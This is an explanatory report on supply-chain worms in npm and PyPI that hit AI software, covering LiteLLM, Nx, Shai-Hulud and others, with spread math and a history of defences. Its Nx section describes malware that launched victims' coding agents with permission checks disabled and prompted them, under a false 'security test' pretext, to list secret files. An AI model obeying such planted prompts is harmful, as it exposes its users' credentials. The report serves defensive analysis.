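# Supply-chain worms in AI software: how they spread and how the industry has responded

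## How AI software is assembled from shared packages, and what makes malware a worm

A supply-chain worm is malware that enters a shared software package, steals the credentials of the people and machines that install it, and uses them to infect more packages without an operator's help. A package is reusable code that other software downloads and builds on, and a registry is a public service that stores and distributes packages. The two most important registries for AI are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Worms have hit the registries repeatedly since September 2025, and since early 2026 they have also targeted AI libraries, AI coding tools and the keys to AI services.

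AI developers write only a small part of the code they run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage of an AI system, from collecting data to serving a model. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and indirect dependencies bring the total to 11,508. For every line of code an operator chooses, the system includes nearly four more that the operator did not choose. The package count excludes the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, so the real total is probably higher.

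### From a list of dependencies to a running program

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes a real program that fetches news articles and uses a language model to summarise them. The program is small, but it relies on more than 20 libraries. The developer of a similar program might start by listing three dependencies, the packages it needs: one to download web pages, one to extract the text, and LiteLLM, a Python library for calling models from many AI companies. Each package has one or more maintainers, the people or organisations with the right to publish new versions.

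The developer then runs a package manager, such as pip for Python. It downloads the three packages from the registry, then the packages those require, and so on until nothing is missing. A package that is installed because another dependency needs it is called a transitive dependency. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dom-typer, which requires @babel/polyfill, which in turn requires regenerator-runtime. Someone who installs dom-typer also gets the other two, and may never have heard of regenerator-runtime. About 61% of the 1.08 million npm packages in the paper's sample depend on at least one other package.

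AI programs also tend to use the same packages. *ADK Arena* (2026) mapped the links between 51 frameworks for building AI agents and found that 14 depend on LangChain. A breaking change in pydantic, a library that checks the format of data, would affect 75% of the frameworks. The study was about accidental breakage, but a malicious release would spread through the same dependencies.

The developer's list often leaves the exact version open. When someone adds version 1.2.0 of a package through npm, the default rule accepts 1.2.0 and any newer version below 2.0.0, according to *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025). This lets security fixes arrive automatically, but it lets malicious releases in too. In March 2026, attackers put malware into two releases of LiteLLM. FutureSearch, whose engineer reported the malware to PyPI, found in its analysis *LiteLLM Hack* that 2,337 packages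 on PyPI depended directly on LiteLLM at the time, and that the version rules of 2,054 of them (88%) accepted the malicious releases. Most of these exposed packages set a minimum version and no maximum.

A developer can instead pin a dependency to one exact version. But pinning covers only the packages on the developer's own list, and those packages may still accept new versions of their own dependencies. Hao He and colleagues simulated a year of npm updates and found that for projects with 498 or more dependencies, pinning the direct ones did nothing to reduce exposure to malicious updates and could even increase it, because of the way npm resolves conflicting version rules. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in their data were that large. A lock file gives better protection because it records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. However, a package cannot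 pass its lock file on to the software that depends on it. The summariser's developer therefore has to lock these versions in the summariser itself, because the maintainers of its 20-odd libraries can't do so on the developer's behalf.

A package can also contain an install script, which is code that the package manager runs during installation, before anyone uses the package. Legitimate install scripts often compile a component for the machine. The blogger Stéphane Robert points out that the script has all the rights of the developer or machine installing the package, and that the developer often doesn't know the script exists. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm has ignored the install scripts of dependencies since version 12, released in July 2026, unless the project explicitly allows them. Go has never run code at installation. Ready-built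 Python packages don't either, but those that come as source code can.

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code from running later, when a program loads the package. The two malicious LiteLLM releases ran their code at different times. Version 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which many users never use. Version 1.82.8 included a startup file that Python runs every time it starts. Because pip is a Python program, FutureSearch concluded that installing the release with pip was enough to run the malicious code.

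The machine running the summariser holds several things worth stealing. The program needs a key to make paid calls to a model, and that key is often stored in a settings file or an environment variable, a named value that a running program holds and passes to any program it starts. Malicious code in a package runs inside the summariser, so it can read such a variable. The developer's cloud passwords may be stored on the same machine.

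A malicious package can be installed without anyone typing an install command. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how the March malware reached one of the company's engineers. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code for a developer. Cursor can connect to MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an AI assistant through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. When the engineer's copy of Cursor tried to start an old MCP server, a helper tool fetched that server's dependencies afresh. One of them was LiteLLM with no version specified, so the tool fetched the malicious release, which was minutes old. The engineer noticed only because a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until the computer froze.

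### How a new version reaches the registry

To spread from one package to another, malware has to reach a system that can publish packages. Traditionally, that meant a machine that stored a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions of a package. Anyone who copies the token can use it until someone revokes it, and one token often works for every package its owner maintains.

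Many projects publish from a build runner, a temporary machine that tests, builds and publishes software automatically. The best-known provider is GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. The runner follows instructions in a project file called a workflow. Build runners suit worms because they repeatedly install dependencies with nobody watching and often hold secrets they need for the job.

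Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential. The maintainer tells the registry in advance which workflow may publish the package. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes what happens when that workflow runs. The build service gives the workflow a signed statement of its identity, which the workflow sends to the registry. The registry checks the statement against the registration and returns a credential that works only for projects whose maintainers registered that workflow. PyPI introduced the system in 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. On npm, the credential lasts minutes and covers a single package, according to *Stop rotating npm tokens delete them*, the blockchain project Optimism's account of its own switch. In May 2026 a worm took these credentials from the memory of running builds, although npm's documentation page *Trusted publishers*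 says that outsiders cannot extract them.

A release published this way usually carries a provenance attestation, a signed record of which repository and workflow produced it. Users can check it to confirm that the release came from the project's normal build process and not from an attacker's computer. The attestation doesn't show that the code is safe, as npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns. Someone who takes over the build workflow gets a genuine attestation for a malicious release. For this reason, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of how well such records expose stolen credentials, excludes attackers who control the workflow.

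### A poisoned package, a campaign and a worm

Reporters and security companies often use "worm" for any large attack on a registry, so it helps to ask who picks the next victim.

A poisoned package can harm the people who install it without spreading to other packages. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests. Everyone who installed them was at risk, but the malware did not publish infected versions of other packages. Typosquatting, which means publishing a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one, usually doesn't infect other packages either.

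In an operator-run campaign, such as the LiteLLM incident, people carry the attack from one victim to the next. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process and that attackers had already compromised. Attackers seem to have used credentials stolen there to upload the malicious releases directly to PyPI. The malware then collected secrets and sent them to the attackers. It also tried to move between machines inside a victim's computing cluster, as a worm would, but it did not publish infected packages, so each move to a new project required a human decision.

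A worm spreads from one package to others by itself. According to the network company Akamai, the worm called Shai-Hulud steals a publishing token, lists every package the token can reach, and injects malicious code into them. Each newly infected package then does the same to its own users. The first real outbreak worked this way in September 2025, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA called it a self-replicating worm in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

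"Worm" is a slightly awkward name for malware that spreads through packages. The US government's security glossary, as reprinted in IADC's *Worm*, defines a worm as a complete program in its own right that copies itself and travels over networks. An explainer from the engineering society IEEE adds that a virus, by contrast, needs a host program to carry it. Package malware travels inside a host and depends on someone installing that host, so on a strict reading it is part virus. But build runners install packages all day with no person involved, and the malware copies itself from package to package automatically. That automatic copying is what matters for predicting how far an outbreak spreads.

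A worm attack still involves people, since somebody has to infect the first package. The code-security company Semgrep, in *Why Do Worms Work* (2026), traces most early entries to phishing emails sent to maintainers and some later ones to badly configured build workflows. The same attackers may also use stolen passwords by hand while the worm is still spreading, so one incident can include both manual and automated activity.

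### Three meanings of "targeting AI"

An attack can target AI developers through the packages it infects, even if the malware itself has nothing to do with AI. In May 2026, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, a worm's operators published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for using the French company Mistral's models, alongside more than 170 npm packages.

An attack can also target things that only AI users have, by stealing keys to AI services or changing a coding agent's settings so that it acts on the attacker's behalf. Malware can do this from any package, including one unrelated to AI. The LiteLLM malware fits both descriptions to some extent, since it was in an AI library and collected environment variables, where AI keys are commonly stored.

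Finally, an attack can spread through an agent's instructions. An agent reads a malicious message or document, follows it, and copies the text somewhere that another agent will read. A package worm spreads using stolen tokens and install scripts, whereas this kind spreads because language models follow the text. Researchers have built such worms in the laboratory, including *AgentWorm* (2026). A package worm that hits AI companies is a different kind of attack, though the two are easy to confuse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns about attacks spreading between agents, but it classifies the npm worm of November 2025 as ordinary executable malware, not as evidence of an epidemic carried by models. FutureSearch's engineer likewise stressed that no one had tricked a language model; an AI tool downloaded a bad package, as any other program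 might have.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Whether a package worm takes off depends on a short multiplication. For one infected release:

> new infected publishers = installs while the release is live × share that run the payload × share holding usable publishing rights

The payload is the malicious part of the code, and a publisher is a person or build system that can publish packages. The number of publishers the worm newly infects, multiplied by the number of packages each one controls, gives the number of infected packages in the next generation, R.

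Suppose, using invented numbers, that an infected package gets 400 installs before the registry removes it. The payload runs on half of those machines, and 1% of those 200 hold usable publishing rights, so the worm gains 2 new publishers. Each controls 5 packages, so the worm spreads to 10 more packages. If these rates hold, those 10 lead to 100, and the 100 to 1,000.

The table, also invented, shows what happens to R when defenders change one thing or several.

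| Situation | Installs while live | Run the payload | Hold usable rights | New publishers | Packages each | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 400 | 50% | 1% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Registry removes releases four times as fast | 100 | 50% | 1% | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Most users block install scripts | 400 | 10% | 1% | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fast removal and blocked scripts | 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
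| Most publishers use short-lived, single-package credentials | 400 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

If R is above one, each generation is on average larger than the last, and the outbreak grows until it runs short of new publishers or somebody changes the conditions. If R is below one, the outbreak dies out. In the table, neither fast removal nor blocked scripts alone brings R below one, but together they do, because the factors multiply.

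This is the standard mathematics of a branching process, in which each infected individual produces a random number of new ones. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that poison themselves, uses the same model with its own three factors. It also states that when R is below one, the chance that anything is still spreading after t generations is at most the starting number of infections times R to the power t. With one infected package and R at 0.5, the chance that it is still spreading after five generations is at most 1 in 32. An outbreak with R above one can still die out early if the first few victims happen to have nothing to publish.

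A single R for the whole outbreak is probably misleading for package worms, because packages differ so much in popularity. Suppose (invented numbers again) that the first infected package is a famous one with 50,000 installs while live, and the other figures stay as in the undefended case. The worm gains 250 publishers and 1,250 packages. But most of those packages are obscure and get perhaps 20 installs each before removal, which puts R at 0.5 from then on. The outbreak is now shrinking, but it will still infect about 2,500 packages in total before it ends. So a large count of infected packages doesn't prove that a worm was spreading well, because it may only have started in a popular package. However, according to Semgrep, small packages have fewer people watching them, so a malicious release can stay up longer, which would raise R.

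Figures exist for some of the factors. PyPI logged 46,996 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM releases in 46 minutes, or about a thousand a minute, so removing a popular package even a minute sooner matters. Of those downloads, 23,142 were pip installs of the version whose payload ran at installation, so the share that ran the payload was around half or more. Downloads overstate the number of victims, since one build runner may fetch the same package many times. For packages per publisher, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the first npm worm targeted the top 20 packages in each victim's account. The LiteLLM case doesn't show the remaining factor, the share of machines with usable publishing rights, because that malware never tried to publish.

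Most defences act mainly on one of the four factors. Quick detection and removal, lock files, and cooldowns reduce installs while the release is live. A cooldown is a rule that refuses package versions younger than a set age. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from past attacks with stolen credentials and found that a strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them. Blocking install scripts lowers the share of installs that run the payload, but it helps less if the attacker can make the code run when the package is loaded, as happened with mistralai. Trusted publishing and requiring a maintainer to approve each release by hand both lower the share that hold usable publishing rights. With trusted publishing, a thief who searches a developer's laptop finds no publishing token. Limiting each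 credential to one package reduces the number of packages an attacker can infect per publisher.

R measures only spread. A machine with no publishing rights adds nothing to R, but the malware still copies its cloud passwords and AI keys. The stolen passwords and keys keep working until their owner replaces them, even after the registry has removed the last infected package.

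## Warnings and near misses, 2016 to mid-2025

Developer Sam Saccone described how an npm worm would work almost ten years before one caused a large outbreak. He found the problem on 1 January 2016 and sent npm a proof of concept three days later. The public learned of it in March, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a note.

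### The 2016 disclosure and npm's answer

The worm relied on a combination of ordinary features rather than a bug, according to CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016). Version rules let in new releases of a dependency automatically. Developers stayed logged in to npm until they chose to log out, so an install script could publish packages in their name. Most JavaScript developers also used the same registry.

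CERT/CC also described how such a worm would spread. An attacker persuades a package owner to install an infected package. Its install script publishes a new malicious package from the owner's account, adds it as a dependency to the owner's other packages, and releases a new version of each as a small bug fix. Projects that accept bug fixes automatically then install the worm, which can spread again through any of their developers who own packages. The worm of September 2025 put its code directly into the victim's packages instead of adding a dependency, but otherwise spread in much the same way.

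Saccone's *npm hydra worm disclosure* used PhoneGap, a tool for building mobile apps, as an example. PhoneGap depended on 463 packages, and 276 npm accounts could publish new versions of them. If the owner of any one of those accounts installed the worm, it could reach PhoneGap.

Saccone suggested that npm make login tokens expire and require two-factor authentication for publishing. Within days, npm replied that the system worked as intended and that it had no current plans to change it. In its statement to CERT/CC, npm argued that install scripts were essential to how it and many other package managers worked. It said anything short of turning them off would require predicting what each script would do, which it compared to an unsolvable problem in computer science. npm concluded in *Package install scripts vulnerability* that the scripts' usefulness outweighed the risk of worms.

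npm planned to catch a worm after it had started spreading. It monitored how often people published packages and expected a worm to set off alarms. It could then stop all publishing, while still allowing installs, and restore the last good version of each infected package. In terms of the spread formula, this would reduce installs while a release was live, but nearly every install would still run the payload.

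Users could turn off install scripts themselves. Bruant (2016), in *Defeating the npm worm*, objected that npm had changed no defaults, so users who did nothing were still at risk. Snyk's *How to prevent malicious packages* (2016) was milder and called the problem an insecure default more than a vulnerability. npm continued to run install scripts by default until July 2026.

npm was right that nobody can reliably predict what a script will do. But this was not much of an answer to Saccone, because expiring tokens and two-factor publishing don't require anyone to predict it. npm did say that it was working on two-factor authentication, and it had introduced it by 2018, as an option.

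### eslint-scope, July 2018

On 12 July 2018, an attacker published malicious versions of two packages from ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), one of its maintainers had reused their npm password on other sites and had not turned on two-factor authentication. The attacker published the first malicious version at 9:49 UTC, withdrew it 36 minutes later, and published the second, of eslint-scope, at 10:40. A user reported the second at 11:17, and npm removed it at 12:37.

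The install script fetched code from a public text-sharing site. That code sent the attacker the user's npm settings file, which typically contains a publishing token. In its *Incident report* (2018), npm estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, but found no evidence that the attacker had obtained or used any. npm revoked all tokens anyway, which forced every user to log in again.

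In *How to build an npm worm*, written the same day, Jamie called the malware a worm that had failed because of a bug. But the code that ESLint and npm described only sent tokens to the attacker. It did not look up the victims' other packages or publish anything, so a person would have had to carry the attack further. It was a poisoned package rather than a worm, though the missing step would have been fairly easy to add because, as Jamie pointed out, the attacker could edit the code on the text-sharing site at any time without releasing a new version of eslint-scope.

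The attacker's mistakes also limited the damage. The install script could run the downloaded code before all of it had arrived, which produced an error that users noticed. The theft also failed if the settings file had more than one line, according to npm's *Community questions following the eslint security incident* (2018). Two imitations appeared over the next four days, and npm's tools caught both. Almost nobody had downloaded them because neither was attached to a popular package.

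npm again defended install scripts, this time by arguing that attackers would simply move their code into the package itself, where users would probably run it soon after installing. That did happen in 2026, with mistralai. npm also said that two-factor authentication would have made the ESLint incident impossible. This is plausible for the original break-in, which relied on a reused password. But Jamie noted that a worm on a machine with a valid token could still publish, whether or not the account's owner had turned two-factor authentication on.

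### How few people most packages depend on

An attacker could have chosen a more damaging target than eslint-scope. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) found that 347 npm packages had greater reach, meaning more packages depended on them directly or indirectly. For this comparison, they also counted packages that used eslint-scope only during development. In another 2018 attack, someone persuaded the maintainer of the event-stream package to give them publishing rights. At least 1,165 other packages had as much reach as event-stream.

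The researchers collected the public records of every npm release up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers, and mapped which packages depended on which. They then calculated each maintainer's reach by combining the reach of all the packages that person could publish.

The average package relied on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages had risen to 391, from 59 in 2015. To estimate what several hijacked accounts could do together, the researchers started with the maintainer who could affect the most packages, then repeatedly added whoever increased the total most. Twenty maintainers were enough to affect more than half of npm. The average maintainer controlled almost 4.5 packages, which gives a rough idea of how many packages a worm would gain with each account it hijacked.

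These figures probably overstate how far a malicious release would travel. The map ignored version rules, so it counted packages that had pinned a safe version. It also gave abandoned packages the same weight as popular ones. He and colleagues weighted packages by downloads, using a 2023 network of 1.57 million npm packages. They estimated that hijacking one of the 1,000 most influential packages would affect an average of 1.93% of npm downloads. At the 2024 rate of about 12 billion downloads a day, that is about 230 million a day.

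The same concentration could help defenders. In a simulation by He and colleagues, average damage fell by 30% when the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. The reduction rose to 76% when those packages could also pass their locked versions on to users, which npm does not allow. Both results are better read as upper limits, because they assume that reviewers spot every malicious update immediately.

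PyPI is concentrated too. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) found that 730 of 718,750 packages, or 0.10%, accounted for about 80% of the effect that better or worse maintenance would have across PyPI. The study modelled maintenance, not malware. It classed 42.6% of the 730 as having a single maintainer, but this may be too high because it counted any repository owned by an individual as having one maintainer, even if other people helped to run it.

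The number of dependencies doesn't explain why npm had the first big worm and Maven, the main Java registry, did not. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. npm projects averaged about 84 dependencies and Maven projects about 80, even though the npm count included development tools and the Maven count did not. The average ratio of indirect to direct dependencies was 24.7 for Maven, 4.3 for npm and 1.5 for PyPI. npm's install scripts and stored tokens seem more likely reasons for the worm, but Arafat did not test them.

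### PyTorch's nightly builds, December 2022

The first of two notable attacks on AI libraries in this period targeted PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building AI models. PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which are test versions with the latest changes. These builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so an attacker was able to upload a malicious package under it without stealing an account.

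When PyPI and PyTorch's own package index offered a package with the same name, pip installed the one from PyPI. PyTorch (2022) warned that people who installed its Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 had therefore received a malicious package. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

The malware collected environment variables, the user's SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It hid the data in encrypted requests to look up internet addresses. But it ran only when a program loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it probably lost nothing. The malware was not a worm either, because it did not try to publish packages.

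PyTorch learned of the attack on 30 December. It removed the affected builds, renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton, and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. According to the cloud-security company Wiz (2022), the person behind the package said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Victims had no obvious way to check this, so the safe response was to replace any password or key the malware could have read.

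The attack worked because the same name could lead to different code. Newer AI tools have a related weakness. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 370 MCP servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their name in the public registry. The programs using them received no notice of the change.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

The attack on Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images, went through the project's build system. According to the summary quoted in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (Schneier, 2024), the library had almost 60 million downloads, and somebody had already reported the weakness that the attacker used. The weakness was a script injection in GitHub Actions, where a workflow inserts text written by outsiders into a command, so carefully written text can run as code.

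The attacker then used cache poisoning, as Gooding (2024) explained in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*. Build runners often save files in a shared cache to speed up later builds. If an attacker puts a tampered file there, a later build may include it in an official release, even though the project's published source code looks normal.

Four malicious releases of Ultralytics came out between 4 and 7 December. PyPI (2024) traced the attack to the project's workflows and then to its publishing token, and said the attacker had not used any flaw in PyPI itself. Gooding reported that the project had failed to replace the compromised token. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reported that the malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours.

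The payload used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which made it easy to notice. One user saw their processor running at 100%, and others found that the code on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. The malware did not spread to other packages.

Socket, citing Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, reported that trusted publishing and provenance attestations helped people work out what had happened. They could not prevent the attack, because it came through the project's own build process, and an old token gave the attacker another way in. PyPI advised compromised projects to replace every long-lived secret, even without proof of theft. In May 2026, a worm also used a project's build system, publishing infected packages through the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

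### Why no large worm came before 2025

CERT/CC published the basic method for an npm worm in 2016, so ignorance is not a good explanation for the delay. By 2018, npm packages already relied heavily on one another and a small number of accounts could reach much of the registry, so attackers didn't have to wait for npm to become more connected.

Jamie suggested in 2018 that the people capable of building a worm were decent, or had something to lose if others started exploiting the weakness. This conjecture may well be true of most JavaScript developers, but one exception is enough to create a worm, and the eslint-scope attacker was already willing to steal tokens.

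npm's defences may have discouraged early attempts at a worm, but there is no direct evidence of this. npm had said publicly that it watched for bursts of publishing and could stop them. It responded quickly to eslint-scope, but that incident did not test this monitoring because the malware did not publish anything. When a worm did arrive, researchers found more than 180 infected packages, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). Whatever monitoring npm had by then did not keep the outbreak small.

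Safer habits may have helped a little. A study by He and colleagues found that npm developers had been pinning more of their dependencies since about 2020, and that 44% of the GitHub projects in its data had a shared lock file. Two-factor authentication also made it harder to take over an account with a stolen password. But these protections were still in place in September 2025, so they can't explain why a worm succeeded then and not earlier.

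There is better evidence for luck, at least in the eslint-scope attack, where bugs limited the theft and exposed the attack within hours. However, without those bugs the attacker would have stolen more tokens, but the malware still would not have been a worm. Attackers may also have had little reason to build one. The Ultralytics attacker could mine cryptocurrency on many machines by hijacking a single popular library, and spreading to hundreds of packages would have drawn more attention. This explanation is also conjecture, but it fits the known cases better than the idea that a worm was too difficult to build. If only a few people ever seriously considered building a worm, the long wait for one may have been mostly chance.

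## The first npm worms, August to December 2025

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that JavaScript teams use to build and test their projects. Nx had about 6 million installs a week. The malware stole credentials from more than a thousand developers, but it was not a worm because it did not publish infected versions of other packages. Unusually, it used the AI tools on its victims' machines to look for secrets. The first npm worm, which appeared less than three weeks later, may have started with credentials stolen in this attack.

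### Nx and its victims' AI tools

The attackers got into Nx through a workflow that checked the titles of proposed changes. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the workflow had the same script-injection weakness as the one at Ultralytics. It also ran with the project's own permissions, even when a stranger proposed the change. The attackers put commands in a title and obtained a GitHub token that could alter the repository. They used it to replace a build script and start the publishing workflow, which gave their script access to Nx's npm publishing token.

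The GitHub token was this powerful because the Nx repository still used an old default. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for workflows in new repositories, but it did not change the settings of existing ones. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the faulty workflow entered the project on 21 August, and a security researcher pointed it out publicly about six hours later. The Nx team tried to remove it the next day, but the old copy stayed reachable, and the attackers used it on 24 August.

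The malicious releases were available for four hours. They lacked provenance attestations because they had not come through Nx's normal build process. The missing attestations helped the team work out what had happened, but did not protect users, because npm installs packages without them.

The malware's install script collected environment variables and tokens in the usual way. It then looked for the command-line coding agents for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found, with permission checks switched off. It prompted the agent to search the computer and save a list of files that might contain secrets. At first the attackers asked mainly for cryptocurrency wallets and keys. In later releases they told the agent that it was doing an authorised security test, or simply that its job was to find files.

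The attackers' attempts to use victims' AI tools often failed. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, about half of the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. The prompt's mention of penetration testing caused some of the refusals, so the attackers' cover story may have backfired.

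Many other attempts failed for more ordinary reasons. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could open stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Some attempts failed because the user had run out of credit with the AI company. In many cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz concluded that the AI tools helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases.

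GitGuardian (2025), a company that finds leaked passwords and keys, got a similar result. The malware tried to use an AI tool on 366 systems, and the tool produced the list on 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian found AI tools on only 33% of infected systems, against Wiz's 50%, perhaps because the companies had different samples. It suggested that refusals explained many of the failures, but if Wiz's refusal rates hold for GitGuardian's sample, refusals explain perhaps a third of the failures and technical problems explain most of the rest.

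The AI search added little to what the attackers got. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files the search produced, most of them keys to AI services and cloud platforms. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets exposed in the whole attack, about half of which still worked when the company checked. Ordinary code that read a few well-known locations was much more effective at stealing secrets than an agent given a vague request.

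The malware put the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. Wiz thought the attackers did this to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. Because the repositories were public, anyone else could copy the secrets too. GitHub deleted the repositories, but more than a day later almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. The attackers used some of these tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 6,700 such repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767.

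GitHub had revoked most of the leaked GitHub tokens by the evening of 30 August. Leaked npm tokens were revoked more slowly. When Wiz published its analysis, more than 40% of them, almost 100, could still give an attacker access to npm accounts.

### Shai-Hulud, step by step

The attackers may have used some of those leftover tokens to start Shai-Hulud. The first infected package that ReversingLabs identified was rxnt-authentication, published at 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. It is unclear how the attackers got into the account that published it. Wiz linked the worm to tokens stolen in the Nx attack, based on who the victims were, while Trend Micro described a phishing email. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) says only that the outbreak probably began with credential theft, which fits both explanations. Both could be right, because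 the attackers released the worm more than once.

After that, the worm repeated the same steps on each victim's machine. When a developer or build runner installed an infected package, npm put the files in place and then ran the package's post-install script. The script started the worm, a single JavaScript file.

The worm then searched for secrets in environment variables and npm's settings file. It also downloaded TruffleHog, a legitimate program that companies use to find passwords in their own code, and scanned the victim's files with it. On cloud machines, it tried to obtain the temporary credentials that the cloud provider issues to programs running there.

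If the worm found an npm token, it tested the token by querying the registry for the account it belonged to. An expired token would produce an error. A successful reply showed that the token worked but not that it could publish, which the next step tested.

The worm looked up the packages that the account maintained and downloaded them. It added its own file and a post-install script to each, then published the result as a new version under the package's usual name. Anyone whose version rules accepted the new release could install it without noticing, and the worm then repeated these steps on their machine. One of the better-known infected packages was @ctrl/tinycolor, which handles colours. The worm also infected 13 other packages published under the @ctrl name, including one for torrent files and one for emoji.

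The worm also used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository named Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, and saved the stolen secrets there. It copied some organisations' private repositories into public ones under a personal account. It added a workflow to other repositories that the token could reach. The workflow sent each repository's build secrets to the attackers whenever it ran, so cleaning the infected laptop did not end the theft.

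People kept changing the worm while it spread. *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages* (Pandya, van der Zee and Brown, 2025) identifies seven versions, all released within about 31 hours. The worm could not edit its own code, so a person must have made and released each version. Most changes fixed bugs or removed steps that might attract attention. The fourth version raised the number of packages the worm would try to infect per maintainer from 10 to 20.

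That last change probably made little difference. SecurityWeek's *Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack* reported over 180 infected packages and more than 40 hijacked accounts, or about four or five packages per account. This is close to the average of almost 4.5 that Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2018. A limit of 20 matters only for the few maintainers with many more packages than that.

The worm did spread by itself, though its operators apparently also restarted it several times. Its fifth and sixth versions kept infecting packages after the seventh had appeared. Pandya and colleagues thought this was because the older copies had found new accounts to use, not because the attackers preferred them. The speed also suggests automation, since six infected packages came out in four seconds on the first afternoon.

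The outbreak lasted about three days. GitHub, which owns npm, wrote in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it had removed the infected packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. Checkmarx reported in *NPM Hit By Shai-Hulud, The Self-Replicating Supply Chain Attack* (2025) that by 18 September it had seen no new infections for 24 hours. But Pandya and colleagues had also expected the worm to run out of credentials to steal. Either cause would have stopped new infections suddenly, so the end of the outbreak doesn't prove that the block worked. Attackers can also easily evade such a block by changing the code, and the November worm used different files.

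### About 200 packages, in more than 500 versions

Reports of the outbreak's size differ mainly because some count packages and others count infected versions. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. Checkmarx gives nearly 200 packages and about 600 versions, and Krebs on Security reported at least 187 packages while the worm was still spreading. However, CISA, CERT/CC and GitHub all report more than 500 packages.

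The larger figure is almost certainly a count of package versions. CISA took its number from two security companies, StepSecurity and Socket. Socket's list, which Pandya and colleagues published, gives a total of 526 packages, but each entry is one version of a package, and the list contains only 198 different packages. Two groups of packages, @operato and @things-factory, have 20 members between them but account for 191 of the entries. One member, @operato/board, appears 17 times. Packages may appear repeatedly because several infected machines held tokens for them, or because one machine ran the worm more than once.

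GitHub doesn't explain what it counted, but it was probably versions, because its number is so close to Socket's. Shai-Hulud therefore infected between 500 and 700 versions of about 200 packages. The upper figure comes from SecurityWeek's earlier article, which reported more than 700 malicious versions.

Neither number is a good measure of how many people were at risk. A week before Shai-Hulud, attackers used a phishing email to put malware into 18 packages with over 2.5 billion combined weekly downloads, according to SecurityWeek. They ran that attack by hand, and it involved a tenth as many packages as Shai-Hulud, but far more software depended on those packages.

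Shai-Hulud did not particularly target AI software. It spread to whatever packages its stolen tokens could publish, and only two of the 198 packages, mcp-knowledge-base and mcp-knowledge-graph, have names that suggest a connection with MCP. The victims included CrowdStrike, a large security company. Socket's list has 12 packages with CrowdStrike's name, each in two infected versions.

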